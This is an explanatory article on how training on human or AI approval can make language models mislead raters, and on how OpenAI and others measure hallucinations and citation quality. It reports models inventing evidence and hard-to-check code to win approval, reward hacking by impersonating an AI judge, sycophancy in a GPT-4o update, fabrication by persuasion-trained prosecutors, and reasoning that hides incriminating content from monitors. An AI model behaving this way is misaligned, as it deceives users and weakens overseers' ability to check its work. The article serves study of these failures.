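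The raters don't seem to have become careless. Story raters used the full three minutes for both versions, and program raters spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds against 540). But the answers had changed. Before RLHF, a model might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, which revealed its error. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model made up quotations full of economic statistics, which a rater cited as the reason for agreeing. In the programming task, one trained model's program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The version from before training passed 58.3%, but its code was clear enough for raters to find the bug.

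A developer has the model's weights and might hope to detect these errors from its internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried this with a probe, a small classifier that reads that activity. The technique had been almost perfect at spotting bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on a model trained on approval.

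As a control, they trained the models directly on correctness. Accuracy rose, and raters accepted far fewer of the remaining errors than they did after training on the proxies. This supports the hypothesis, but the support is weaker than it seems for the stories. Training on correctness did not reward the model for explaining its answers well, so many raters answered "I'm not sure", which the scoring treated as disagreement.

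### The missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report that they found the bugs after rerunning the story experiment. Their trained models chose answer A nearly every time, or answer B nearly every time. A model that is learning to read stories shouldn't do that, so they went through the code.

The reward model never received the story. It scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so it couldn't tell real quotations from invented ones. The language model did receive the story, but during training the code cut it off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened texts, and it judged that about 86 to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question.

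Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper never mentions any of this, which is nearly right. An appendix lists what the reward model received, and the list doesn't include the story. But it also leaves the story out of the language model's input, which did contain part of it, so a reader would probably have assumed the omission was shorthand.

They then repaired the setting that used the Chatbot Arena reward model, giving both models the whole story. This required a newer language model, Llama 3.1, that could take longer inputs. They also had it reason before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had slipped from about 52% to about 50%. (An appendix gives 36% to 70% for the repaired run.) The reward hacking, a rising proxy score with falling accuracy, disappeared.

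It is less clear which repair stopped the reward hacking. When Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but removed the full stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the hacking did not return. This result doesn't support their claim elsewhere that the missing text was entirely responsible for the hacking. The full stories clearly let the model learn to answer correctly, but the change of model or instructions may have been enough to stop the hacking.

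The reanalysis also left a lot untested, because each run took eight expensive processors about three days and the researchers had an academic budget. They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often raters would accept the repaired model's errors. They did not rerun the task-specific reward model, although it had the same blind spot. In the programming experiment, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which could encourage dense, unreadable programs. They did not retrain that model either, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The reanalysis therefore weakens the programming result less than the one about stories.

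Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose. They argued that a real rater with little time can't check a long article, and that the judges in the earlier study that supplied their human ratings hadn't seen the stories either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, including a tool that marked which quotations were genuine.

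The reply gives a good reason to study such a setup, but the paper claimed to show what happens under standard RLHF. The critics are right that a developer training a model to answer questions about documents would normally give the reward model those documents. The reanalysis gives no reason to doubt the human measurements, however. After the model was trained to satisfy a judge without the source text, hurried people who had the story in front of them accepted many more wrong answers from it.

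Raters can't reliably reward correct answers when they can't check them, whatever this experiment shows. A rater with no leaflet, search engine or medical training might have to choose between two answers about tarvexin, one giving a limit of 40 milligrams and the other 80. The rater can reward the answer that sounds more like a leaflet, but can't tell which is correct. More raters in the same position would only give a more precise measure of how plausible each answer sounds. The raters in the DeepMind experiment could search the web, which helps with public facts but wouldn't help with a summary of a document they aren't allowed to open.

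### When users do the rating

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can mislead people, and say this has already happened in real products. They point out that the approval in those cases came from users, not paid raters.

The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This tendency to agree with or please users at the expense of accuracy or good judgment is called sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

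OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's view, this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. But the automatic tests, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI followed the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to treat hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release even when user tests look good.

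This is good evidence that training on approval can favour the wrong behaviour at commercial scale, but weaker evidence that it makes factual errors harder to spot. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and gave only an early assessment of the causes. It published no count of false statements before and after the changes. The flattery was also easy to notice once millions of people had the model, even though the trial users had approved of it.

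Similar signs appear in ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to look for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to let Claude make their moral judgments or personal decisions. Severe cases involving false beliefs appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users had rated, those flagged as moderate or severe had more thumbs-up than average. Subject matter could explain some of this, since the flagged conversations were often about relationships or health, and people may rate those more warmly whatever the model tells them.

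Other evidence suggests that the bias towards agreement is usually small. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between answers, including Chatbot Arena votes. An AI rater scored how strongly each answer validated what the person had said. In Chatbot Arena, people chose the more validating answer in 28.4% of pairs and the less validating one in 19.8%, a difference of 8.6 percentage points; the rest were ties in validation. The difference was 10.6 points in a collection from paid crowdworkers and only 1.5 points in one gathered across five countries. Much of the preference for validation came from cases where the person was right and agreement was appropriate.

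When people made false claims about morals or relationships, the difference grew to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but reversed slightly in the five-country collection. The bias a model learns therefore depends a good deal on which people the developer asks and on what topics.

A small bias can still have a large effect if training pushes hard enough. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from a standard result about RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If training finds the best possible trade-off, then

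new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score),

where the score comes from the reward model and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Any behaviour becomes more common if the answers that show it have a higher average value of e^(β × score) than the others.

Leaving out ties, the Chatbot Arena voters chose the more validating answer about 59% of the time. In the usual formula for reward models, that corresponds to a score difference of about 0.36. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its answers before training, and each of those answers scores 0.36 higher than each answer that corrects the user. With β = 1 the share rises to 26%, and with β = 5 it reaches 60%. These figures are only an illustration, because real reward models respond to many other things, including correctness, but they show how a preference that looks weak in the data can dominate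 a trained model. The formula also implies that a model that never endorses the belief before training won't learn to, because training multiplies a starting probability of zero. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the score, just large enough to stop agreement from increasing.

### Judges that have the evidence but lack the skill

Giving the judge all the relevant text doesn't always prevent reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes training a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge read each problem and solution in full. Training on its approval raised accuracy to a peak of about 73%, but accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising.

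By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The experiment shows a risk for developers who replace human raters with AI raters and don't read the answers themselves. It doesn't show that errors became harder for people to detect, since a person would surely notice such text. The researchers could see accuracy falling because these problems had known solutions, but on a task without them, the developer would have seen only the rising reward.

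Also training the same model as a critic helped. The critic argued that each solution was wrong and received a higher reward when the judge agreed. Accuracy then peaked at about 75% and stayed near there, compared with 77% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. But the critic needed a word limit, because without one it wrote so much that the judge sided with it on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right.

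The extreme case is a reward that leaves out correctness. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. They rewarded the models almost entirely for how far they moved another model, playing a juror, towards conviction. Against a sceptical juror, the prosecutors made about one fabricated claim per trial at the start of training and more than six by the end. In the 1804 trial of a man who had shot someone during a ghost scare, one prosecutor claimed that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night, which the evidence did not establish. Honest arguments also moved the juror, but the reward did not favour them over invented ones.

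No people served as jurors. Few developers would reward persuasion alone, though the reward model without the story did something close to this in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Wei and colleagues got their best results by telling the prosecutor which tactics were acceptable, training it on some honest examples, and subtracting reward for misleading tactics. They could penalise fabrication because every trial had a fixed list of evidence against which an AI auditor could check each claim.

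## How OpenAI measures factual errors in ChatGPT

Most questions people ask ChatGPT have no fixed list of evidence to check the answers against, so OpenAI has to find out what is true before it can count a model's mistakes. It has published counts since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but it has changed which conversations it tests, and its recent figures measure something different from the early ones.

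### Counting wrong claims

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the original procedure. OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had several models answer them with web browsing on. An AI rater, which could also search the web, extracted the factual claims from each answer and looked for minor and major errors. OpenAI then calculated the share of claims with any error, which it calls the hallucination rate, and the share of answers with at least one major error.

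The card covers two main models. One, gpt-5-main, answers quickly and replaced GPT-4o. The other, gpt-5-thinking, reasons at length before it answers and replaced o3. OpenAI gives these results in a chart:

| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
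| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

For the two newer models the percentages are close together, but this is largely a coincidence. If 5.9 correct claims make up 90.4% of what gpt-5-main asserts in an average answer, it makes about 6.5 claims, of which 0.6 are wrong. If the wrong claims fell at random, the share of answers with at least one would be

1 − 0.904^6.5 ≈ 48%.

The reported 11.6% is much lower because it leaves out minor errors, and probably also because errors cluster in the same answers. Counting whole answers raises the figure about as much as ignoring minor errors lowers it.

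A model can also improve its hallucination rate by making fewer claims. That may explain a little of gpt-5-main's improvement over GPT-4o, since it made fewer correct claims per answer as well as fewer wrong ones. It can't explain much of gpt-5-thinking's improvement over o3, because wrong claims fell from about 1.1 to 0.3 per answer while correct claims fell only from 7.7 to 7.2.

### Checking the AI rater

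These measurements depend on the AI rater, so OpenAI tested it by having people independently judge claims it had extracted. The people agreed with the AI rater on 75% of the claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the AI rater tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did.

An agreement of 75% sounds poor for measuring an error rate of 4.5%, but it is compatible with a good AI rater. If the AI rater is right on 90% of claims, people are right on 80%, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on

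0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of claims.

The result is the same if the people are right 90% of the time and the AI rater 80%. The only evidence that the AI rater is more accurate is OpenAI's inspection by hand, for which it gives no numbers. The finding is plausible, given that Google DeepMind's AI rater also beat individual human raters, but outsiders cannot check it.

It is also unclear which claims the people judged. In an ordinary sample, the AI rater marked about 10% of claims as wrong. If people had judged such a sample and disputed every one of those verdicts, that would account for only 10 of the 25 percentage points of disagreement. The other 15 or more would have to come from people objecting to claims that the AI rater accepted. So either people raised a lot of false alarms, or OpenAI gave them a sample with far more suspected errors than usual. In both cases, nobody can convert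 the 75% agreement into a margin of error for the published rates.

The check would also have missed any claim that the AI rater failed to extract, because people judged only the extracted claims.

### Rates below 1%

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December with GPT-5.2, used much the same procedure. OpenAI also had a model pick out the prompts on five subjects, none of them medical: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. With browsing, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in all five.

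The reported error rate includes both false claims that the AI rater catches and true claims that it wrongly flags. If that rate is below 1%, the rater can't be wrongly flagging much more than 1% of true claims, but it could still be missing many false ones. For example, if 3% of a model's claims were false and the rater caught a quarter of them, the reported rate would be about 0.75%.

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.2*, warns that the models that detected the errors may make errors themselves. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, a review on the forum LessWrong, praises the use of real queries but expresses surprise that OpenAI didn't check for errors at several levels, adding "or maybe they did?" A reader outside the company can't easily tell whether OpenAI ran such checks.

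Figures from different cards are not comparable either. According to the news site AIgazine, the December charts showed errors in 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims, down from the 4.5% that OpenAI had published in August. Yet the share of its answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI says that it compares new models with the latest versions of old ones, whose results may differ from those at launch. But an update seems unlikely to cut a model's wrong claims by three quarters while increasing its answers with major errors by about half. If AIgazine read the charts correctly, OpenAI had probably changed something about the test, such as the prompts, the AI rater or how long the models reasoned.

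Comparisons within one chart are safer, but the wording affects how large an improvement seems. In the card, OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. In the launch post, it says that answers with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. By AIgazine's figures, the share of answers with a major error fell from 8.8% to 5.8%, a drop of three percentage points, or about a third.

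### Conversations that users flagged

The GPT-5.2 card is the last to give factual error rates for ordinary conversations, counting cards in the series up to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. From March 2026, OpenAI instead reported tests on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error.

| Release | Conversations tested for factual errors | Form of the results |
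|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Representative | Error rates |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Representative | Error rates |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | User-flagged, and a high-stakes set | Relative reductions, in the launch post only |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | User-flagged | Relative reductions, in the launch statement only |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | User-flagged | Relative reductions and a chart |
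| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | User-flagged | A chart |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | User-flagged | A chart |

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) reports 22.5% fewer hallucinations on flagged conversations with web use and 9.6% fewer without it. On questions in areas such as medicine, law and finance, the reductions were 26.8% and 19.7% respectively. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), released the same day, does not cover hallucinations, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no section on them. According to a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up*, GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its whole answers were 18% less likely to contain an error.

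GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts than its predecessor, according to Feedbagel's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*. Someone asking about a drug dose would also want to know how often the model is still wrong, which can't be worked out from a relative reduction alone. The error rate could have fallen from 20% to 9.5%, or from 2% to 0.95%.

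OpenAI tests on hard cases to focus on those where errors harm the user's experience, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Hard cases also make improvements easier to measure. By a standard calculation, a developer would need about 44,000 claims from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 0.8% to 0.64%, but about 850 to detect the same relative fall from 30% to 24%. OpenAI does not present the flagged conversations as typical, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the results "should not be interpreted as hallucination rates observed in production".

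User flags are evidence that only the developer has, and they often come from people with information the AI rater lacks, such as details of their own job or town. But users can flag only the errors they notice, and readers probably wouldn't notice that the trial in Oulu was invented. A test built from flags will therefore contain mostly errors that users can catch for themselves.

Testing on flagged conversations can also make a new model look more accurate than an old one when it isn't. Suppose each model is wrong on 5% of questions, and their errors are unrelated. On the questions the old model got wrong, its original answers have a 100% error rate and the new model's have a 5% error rate. The bias shrinks if the old model answers again, since it may not repeat its mistakes, or if the flags came from several other models. OpenAI says only that the flags came from users of its prior models.

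This matters most for a measure that OpenAI added in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), how often the new model repeats the specific error that the user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, did so significantly less often than GPT-5.5, but made only slightly fewer errors overall. It may have avoided many of the old mistakes and made some new ones.

The improvement reported for GPT-5.5 also depends on whether claims or answers are counted. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its answers were only 3% less likely to contain an error because it made more claims per answer. Taken literally, the first figure would require at least 19% of GPT-5.4's claims to have been wrong, so OpenAI may have meant that 23% fewer claims were wrong. On that reading, if 10% of GPT-5.4's claims were wrong, 7.7% of GPT-5.5's were.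 If errors occurred at random, an increase from 10 claims per answer to about 12.5 would then reduce the share of answers with an error by only 3%. Users get more correct information but are almost as likely to be misled by some part of an answer.

### Reading the model's reasoning

OpenAI has continued to estimate how often its models are deceptive in ordinary conversations. Its recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and other models can check that reasoning for signs of deception. OpenAI counts fabricated facts and citations as deception, along with answers that are more confident than the reasoning behind them. It reported deception in 1.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's production traffic, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking.

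A model's reasoning can help a developer judge whether the model had grounds for its answer. If the reasoning includes a remark that no trial is known but the answer cites a trial in Oulu, the developer can detect the invention without searching a database. The reasoning won't reveal the invention if the false trial also appears there as fact.

The estimates have become harder to interpret. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI found an apparent increase in fabricated facts, but suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it simulated use by having the new model rewrite the last answer in past conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. OpenAI describes the rate of fabricated facts as very low, and says the model that judges them is less precise for this category than for others. When it simulated GPT-5.5, the rates for different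 kinds of misbehaviour typically differed from those in the model's real traffic by a factor of 1.5.

The evidence in a model's reasoning may also be getting weaker. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra also did better on most tests of honest behaviour, so there may be less dishonesty to find, but OpenAI treats the change as a loss of oversight and says it takes the trend seriously.

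### The 4.2% figure

OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* includes a table that lists hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". A reader who remembered the 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking might conclude that little had changed in a year.

The two figures almost certainly measure different things. The table lists the benchmark under alignment, and the post describes a "capability-hallucination" test in which Astra was about three times less likely than Sol to make inaccurate claims about its own abilities. This is consistent with the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2, which is 2.9. So the 4.2% probably concerns statements such as "I have saved the file to your calendar" when the model has no calendar access, rather than statements about drugs or trials.

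OpenAI also changed the rates it had published. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post for Fortune magazine. In copies made from 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. on September 3, Astra's rate was 4.2%. By 5:20 p.m. it was 2%, and Sol's had dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. By the following evening, both had returned to their original values. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model and the set-up, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate. That may well be true, but a few percentage points is a large variation for a rate of 4.2%.

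Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gave barely any details about this benchmark, not even the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much of a change from 4.2% to 2% could be due to chance. With 100 items, the difference would be about two answers. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised that scores shifted just before a launch, but wanted companies to report what had changed. OpenAI does this in Astra's system card with a dated log of corrections. The changes to the launch post became known because the Internet Archive had saved copies.

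### What outsiders can repeat

The conversations are private, so nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the tests on them. The hallucination row in OpenAI's table is also blank for Anthropic's and Google's models, so readers can't use it to compare developers. Outsiders can write their own questions, as the NewsBench project did for current events, and test every developer's model on them.

For GPT-5, OpenAI also ran tests that others can repeat. It took public prompts from LongFact, which has questions written by a language model, and FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people. The model o3 listed the claims in each answer, looked them up in batches of ten, and marked each one true, false or unsure. OpenAI published the exact instructions. By this measure, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, with or without browsing. The grader found more errors in its own answers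 than in those of gpt-5-thinking, which is mildly reassuring. However, few people use ChatGPT mainly to request biographies.

The card's last factual test was SimpleQA, a public set of short questions with fixed answers. gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly and 40% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. OpenAI also calls the 40% a hallucination rate. It is nine times the rate for claims in ordinary conversations, but the questions are hard, the model had no web access, and the calculation counts questions instead of claims. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives hallucination rates on the same test of 49% for the faster model and 52% for an update to it two months later.

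### Why models guess

SimpleQA also shows a problem with ordinary scoring, which counts only correct answers. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22%, so the older model scores higher. But o4-mini answered 75% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 26% for the newer model, which declined to answer about half.

Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues (2025), three of them at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the way most benchmarks are scored helps to keep hallucinations common. These benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Developers who select models for high scores will end up with models that guess.

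Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure of the year when regulators approved tarvexin expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. If it is 60% sure, it expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should say that it doesn't know. At exactly 75%, it makes no difference.

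The table applies this to the SimpleQA results in the GPT-5 card, with penalties of one point (t = 0.5) and three points (t = 0.75). Scores are per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 | 15 | −65 |
| o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 | 8 | −84 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 | −201 |

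With the larger penalty, the small gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher than gpt-5-thinking, which gave more than twice as many correct answers, and all four models would have scored higher by answering nothing. The scoring is a little unfair because nobody had told the models about a penalty. Adam Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated so that a model can adjust to it. Adjusting also requires calibration, because a model that is 95% confident in a false answer will give it at any of these thresholds.

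Following instructions can also conflict with honesty. In a test for GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed images and then asked the model about them. When the prompt required a strict format, such as a single whole number, GPT-5.2 Thinking made up an answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 54% when the format was looser. A format that leaves no room for "I don't know" encourages guessing, much as scoring does when it gives that answer no credit.

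Some outside tests already penalise errors. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The test adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and ignores refusals, which is the rule for t = 0.5. Scores run from −100 to 100. In the paper that introduced the test, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Those models are now old, but the results show that systems with high accuracy can score poorly when wrong answers lose points.

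AA-Omniscience defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, to show how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. By this definition, gpt-5-thinking's SimpleQA results would give a rate of 40/45, or 89%. The same model's hallucination rate can therefore be correctly reported as 4.5%, 40% or 89%, depending on how it is measured.

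### Wrong answer keys

Penalties make it more important that a test's official answers are right, and in hard tests they often aren't. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 hard questions from many academic fields. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse examined its text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research directly contradicts about 29% of the official answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which only a few atoms have ever existed. The exam's makers later reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a similar group of questions.

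The way the makers built the exam probably contributed to this. They kept questions that leading models got wrong, which easily lets in questions with wrong official answers, because even a model that knows the subject will be marked wrong. Reviewers also didn't have to verify an answer in full if that would take more than five minutes. The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis's October 2026 announcement of a new version of its index.

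Errors in the answer key don't necessarily invalidate a comparison between models. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 57.2% on the original exam with tools, against 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and both faced the same faulty questions. But the errors make it hard to know how much of each model's shortfall from 100% comes from its own mistakes. They also lower scores more when wrong answers carry a penalty. On a test of 1,000 questions with 50 wrong official answers, a model that answered everything correctly would score 95% under ordinary marking. With a penalty of three points per wrong answer, it would score 950 − 3 × 50 = 800, or 80%. It could raise its score back to 95% by claiming not to know the answers to those 50 questions.

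## Source links in chatbot answers and how users check them

Users can check a sentence in a chatbot's answer by opening the link beside it and reading the page, though they can't rerun OpenAI's tests. In the tarvexin answer, the link after the dose led to the manufacturer's leaflet, but the sentence about Oulu had no link. Links are the only outside evidence most users get with an answer, so how well answers get checked depends largely on whether the links are sound and whether users open them.

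### How an answer gets its links

A chatbot with a search tool usually starts by turning the question into search queries, such as "tarvexin maximum dose adults". A search engine returns a list of pages. Software cuts the pages into passages, scores each passage by how closely it matches the question, and adds the few that score highest to the model's input, each with a number. The model then writes its answer, under instructions to put a passage's number after any claim that relies on it. The software turns these numbers into links.

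Some systems instead write the answer first, then look for a passage to match each sentence. A model without a search tool can give references only from what it learned in training, so it produces authors, titles and web addresses the same way it produced "Oulu".

When the software copies each address from the search results, the model cannot invent one, but nothing ensures that the sentence agrees with the passage it cites. The model might give 40 milligrams because that figure is in the leaflet or because it was common in the training text, and it can cite the leaflet in either case. In an early article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, about search chatbots such as Bing Chat, the researcher Liu said it was unclear how often the models relied on the retrieved text and how often they departed from it. His team asked crowdworkers to assess citation recall, the share of an answer's statements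 that its citations fully support.

A long list of sources does not show that an answer has high citation recall. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed 16 academic researchers using chatbots for their own work. Three of them noticed long answers with at most five references in the text but many more in the source list, 33 in one case. The chatbot may have found the extra pages in its search but not used them in the answer.

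### Missing, irrelevant and mistaken sources

Some references point to sources that do not exist. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, found that a paper from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, cited "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, supposedly in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. They searched Google Scholar and other large indexes and found no such article, and the generic names suggest that a language model made it up. Indexes have gaps, so a failed search is not quite proof. For another suspicious reference, to a 2021 conference paper, the researchers went through the complete proceedings and confirmed that the paper was not there. Anyone can check whether a source exists in these ways without knowing the subject.

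A real source may not support the sentence that cites it. Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed a researcher who wanted papers on storytelling in the design of health projects. The chatbot mentioned storytelling at the start of its answer, but the papers it recommended were not really about that. The researcher suspected that the prompt was badly worded and had to reread the conversation to find the problem. Another participant said a paper had looked quite relevant from its title, and only reading it showed otherwise.

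Searching a page for the chatbot's wording can miss a relevant passage. One participant looked for "mind perception theory" in a paper and found nothing, then deleted "theory" and found the passage. A user who stopped after the first search would have wrongly concluded that the source was irrelevant.

Finally, a source can support the chatbot's sentence and still be wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) asked people which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. The most recent statistics point to Colombia, but Wikipedia's page on megadiverse countries ranked Venezuela higher. A chatbot that answers "Venezuela" and links to that page has cited it accurately. A user who opens a link can see that a source is missing or irrelevant, but if the source is mistaken, reading it makes the error more convincing. The user will discover the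 error only by finding another source that disagrees.

### Audits of references

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and searched for the titles. About half of the 331,809 references they could read were invalid. The invalid rate was 14% for DeepSeek's V3.1, 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5, 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 95% for a small Hunyuan model from Tencent. It also rose with the stated publication date, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025, as one would expect if the models had seen few papers from 2025 in training.

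These are not error rates for the links in a search chatbot. The researchers asked for 10, 20 or 30 references at once, which pushes a model to guess when it can't produce enough real ones. Turning on web search made no consistent difference, but the researchers used an outside service to turn it on and warn that this may not have activated the developers' full search tools. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

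For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), Ouyang and Narechania put 30 questions to nine chatbots in July 2025 and collected 1,517 references. They gave each source one to four points on each of five criteria, which were being up to date, relevant, authoritative, accurate and objective. ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, averaged 15.48 points out of 20 and gave 9.5 references per answer. Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS averaged 11.65 points and gave four references per answer.

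The totals are hard to interpret. A source that did not exist got one point each for accuracy and relevance, but could still earn four points on each of the other criteria. An invented article with a recent date, a respected journal and a neutral title could score 14, well above Hunyuan's average. The scores also measure the source and its fit with the topic, not whether it supports a particular sentence. They show that some chatbots cite better material than others, but not how many links a user can rely on.

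*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, an earlier study published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reported more alarming results. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism took excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers. They gave each excerpt to eight AI search tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong, according to Fortune (2025). eWeek reported error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

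The task should have been easy, because the researchers chose excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace within its first three results. The tools often guessed when they should have declined to answer, and some invented links. But the 60% figure is not an estimate of how many links fail in ordinary answers. Few people use a chatbot to identify a paragraph they already have, and some of the publishers blocked AI companies' software from reading their sites, which made those articles harder to find. The tools tested are also now old.

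A chatbot can produce dead links even when it can search the web. Yazan and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with web search to prepare answers for their experiment, and some of the links did not work. They had to keep generating answers until they had a set in which every link worked.

### Who opens the links

Ouyang and Narechania also had 12 undergraduates use the nine chatbots. The students had to study each answer and judge how accurate it was, but nobody told them to look at the references. Their rates of hovering over and clicking references were below 25% for every chatbot and highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Their satisfaction ratings were still high, mostly above 4 out of 5.

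The description of the method doesn't say whether the 12% is a share of references or of answers. If students clicked 12% of the references, they opened about one per ChatGPT answer, since each answer had 9.5 on average. That would be a reasonable amount of checking. If they clicked a reference in only 12% of answers, they left about seven in eight answers unchecked. The study covered only 12 students at one university, so it can't tell us much about users in general.

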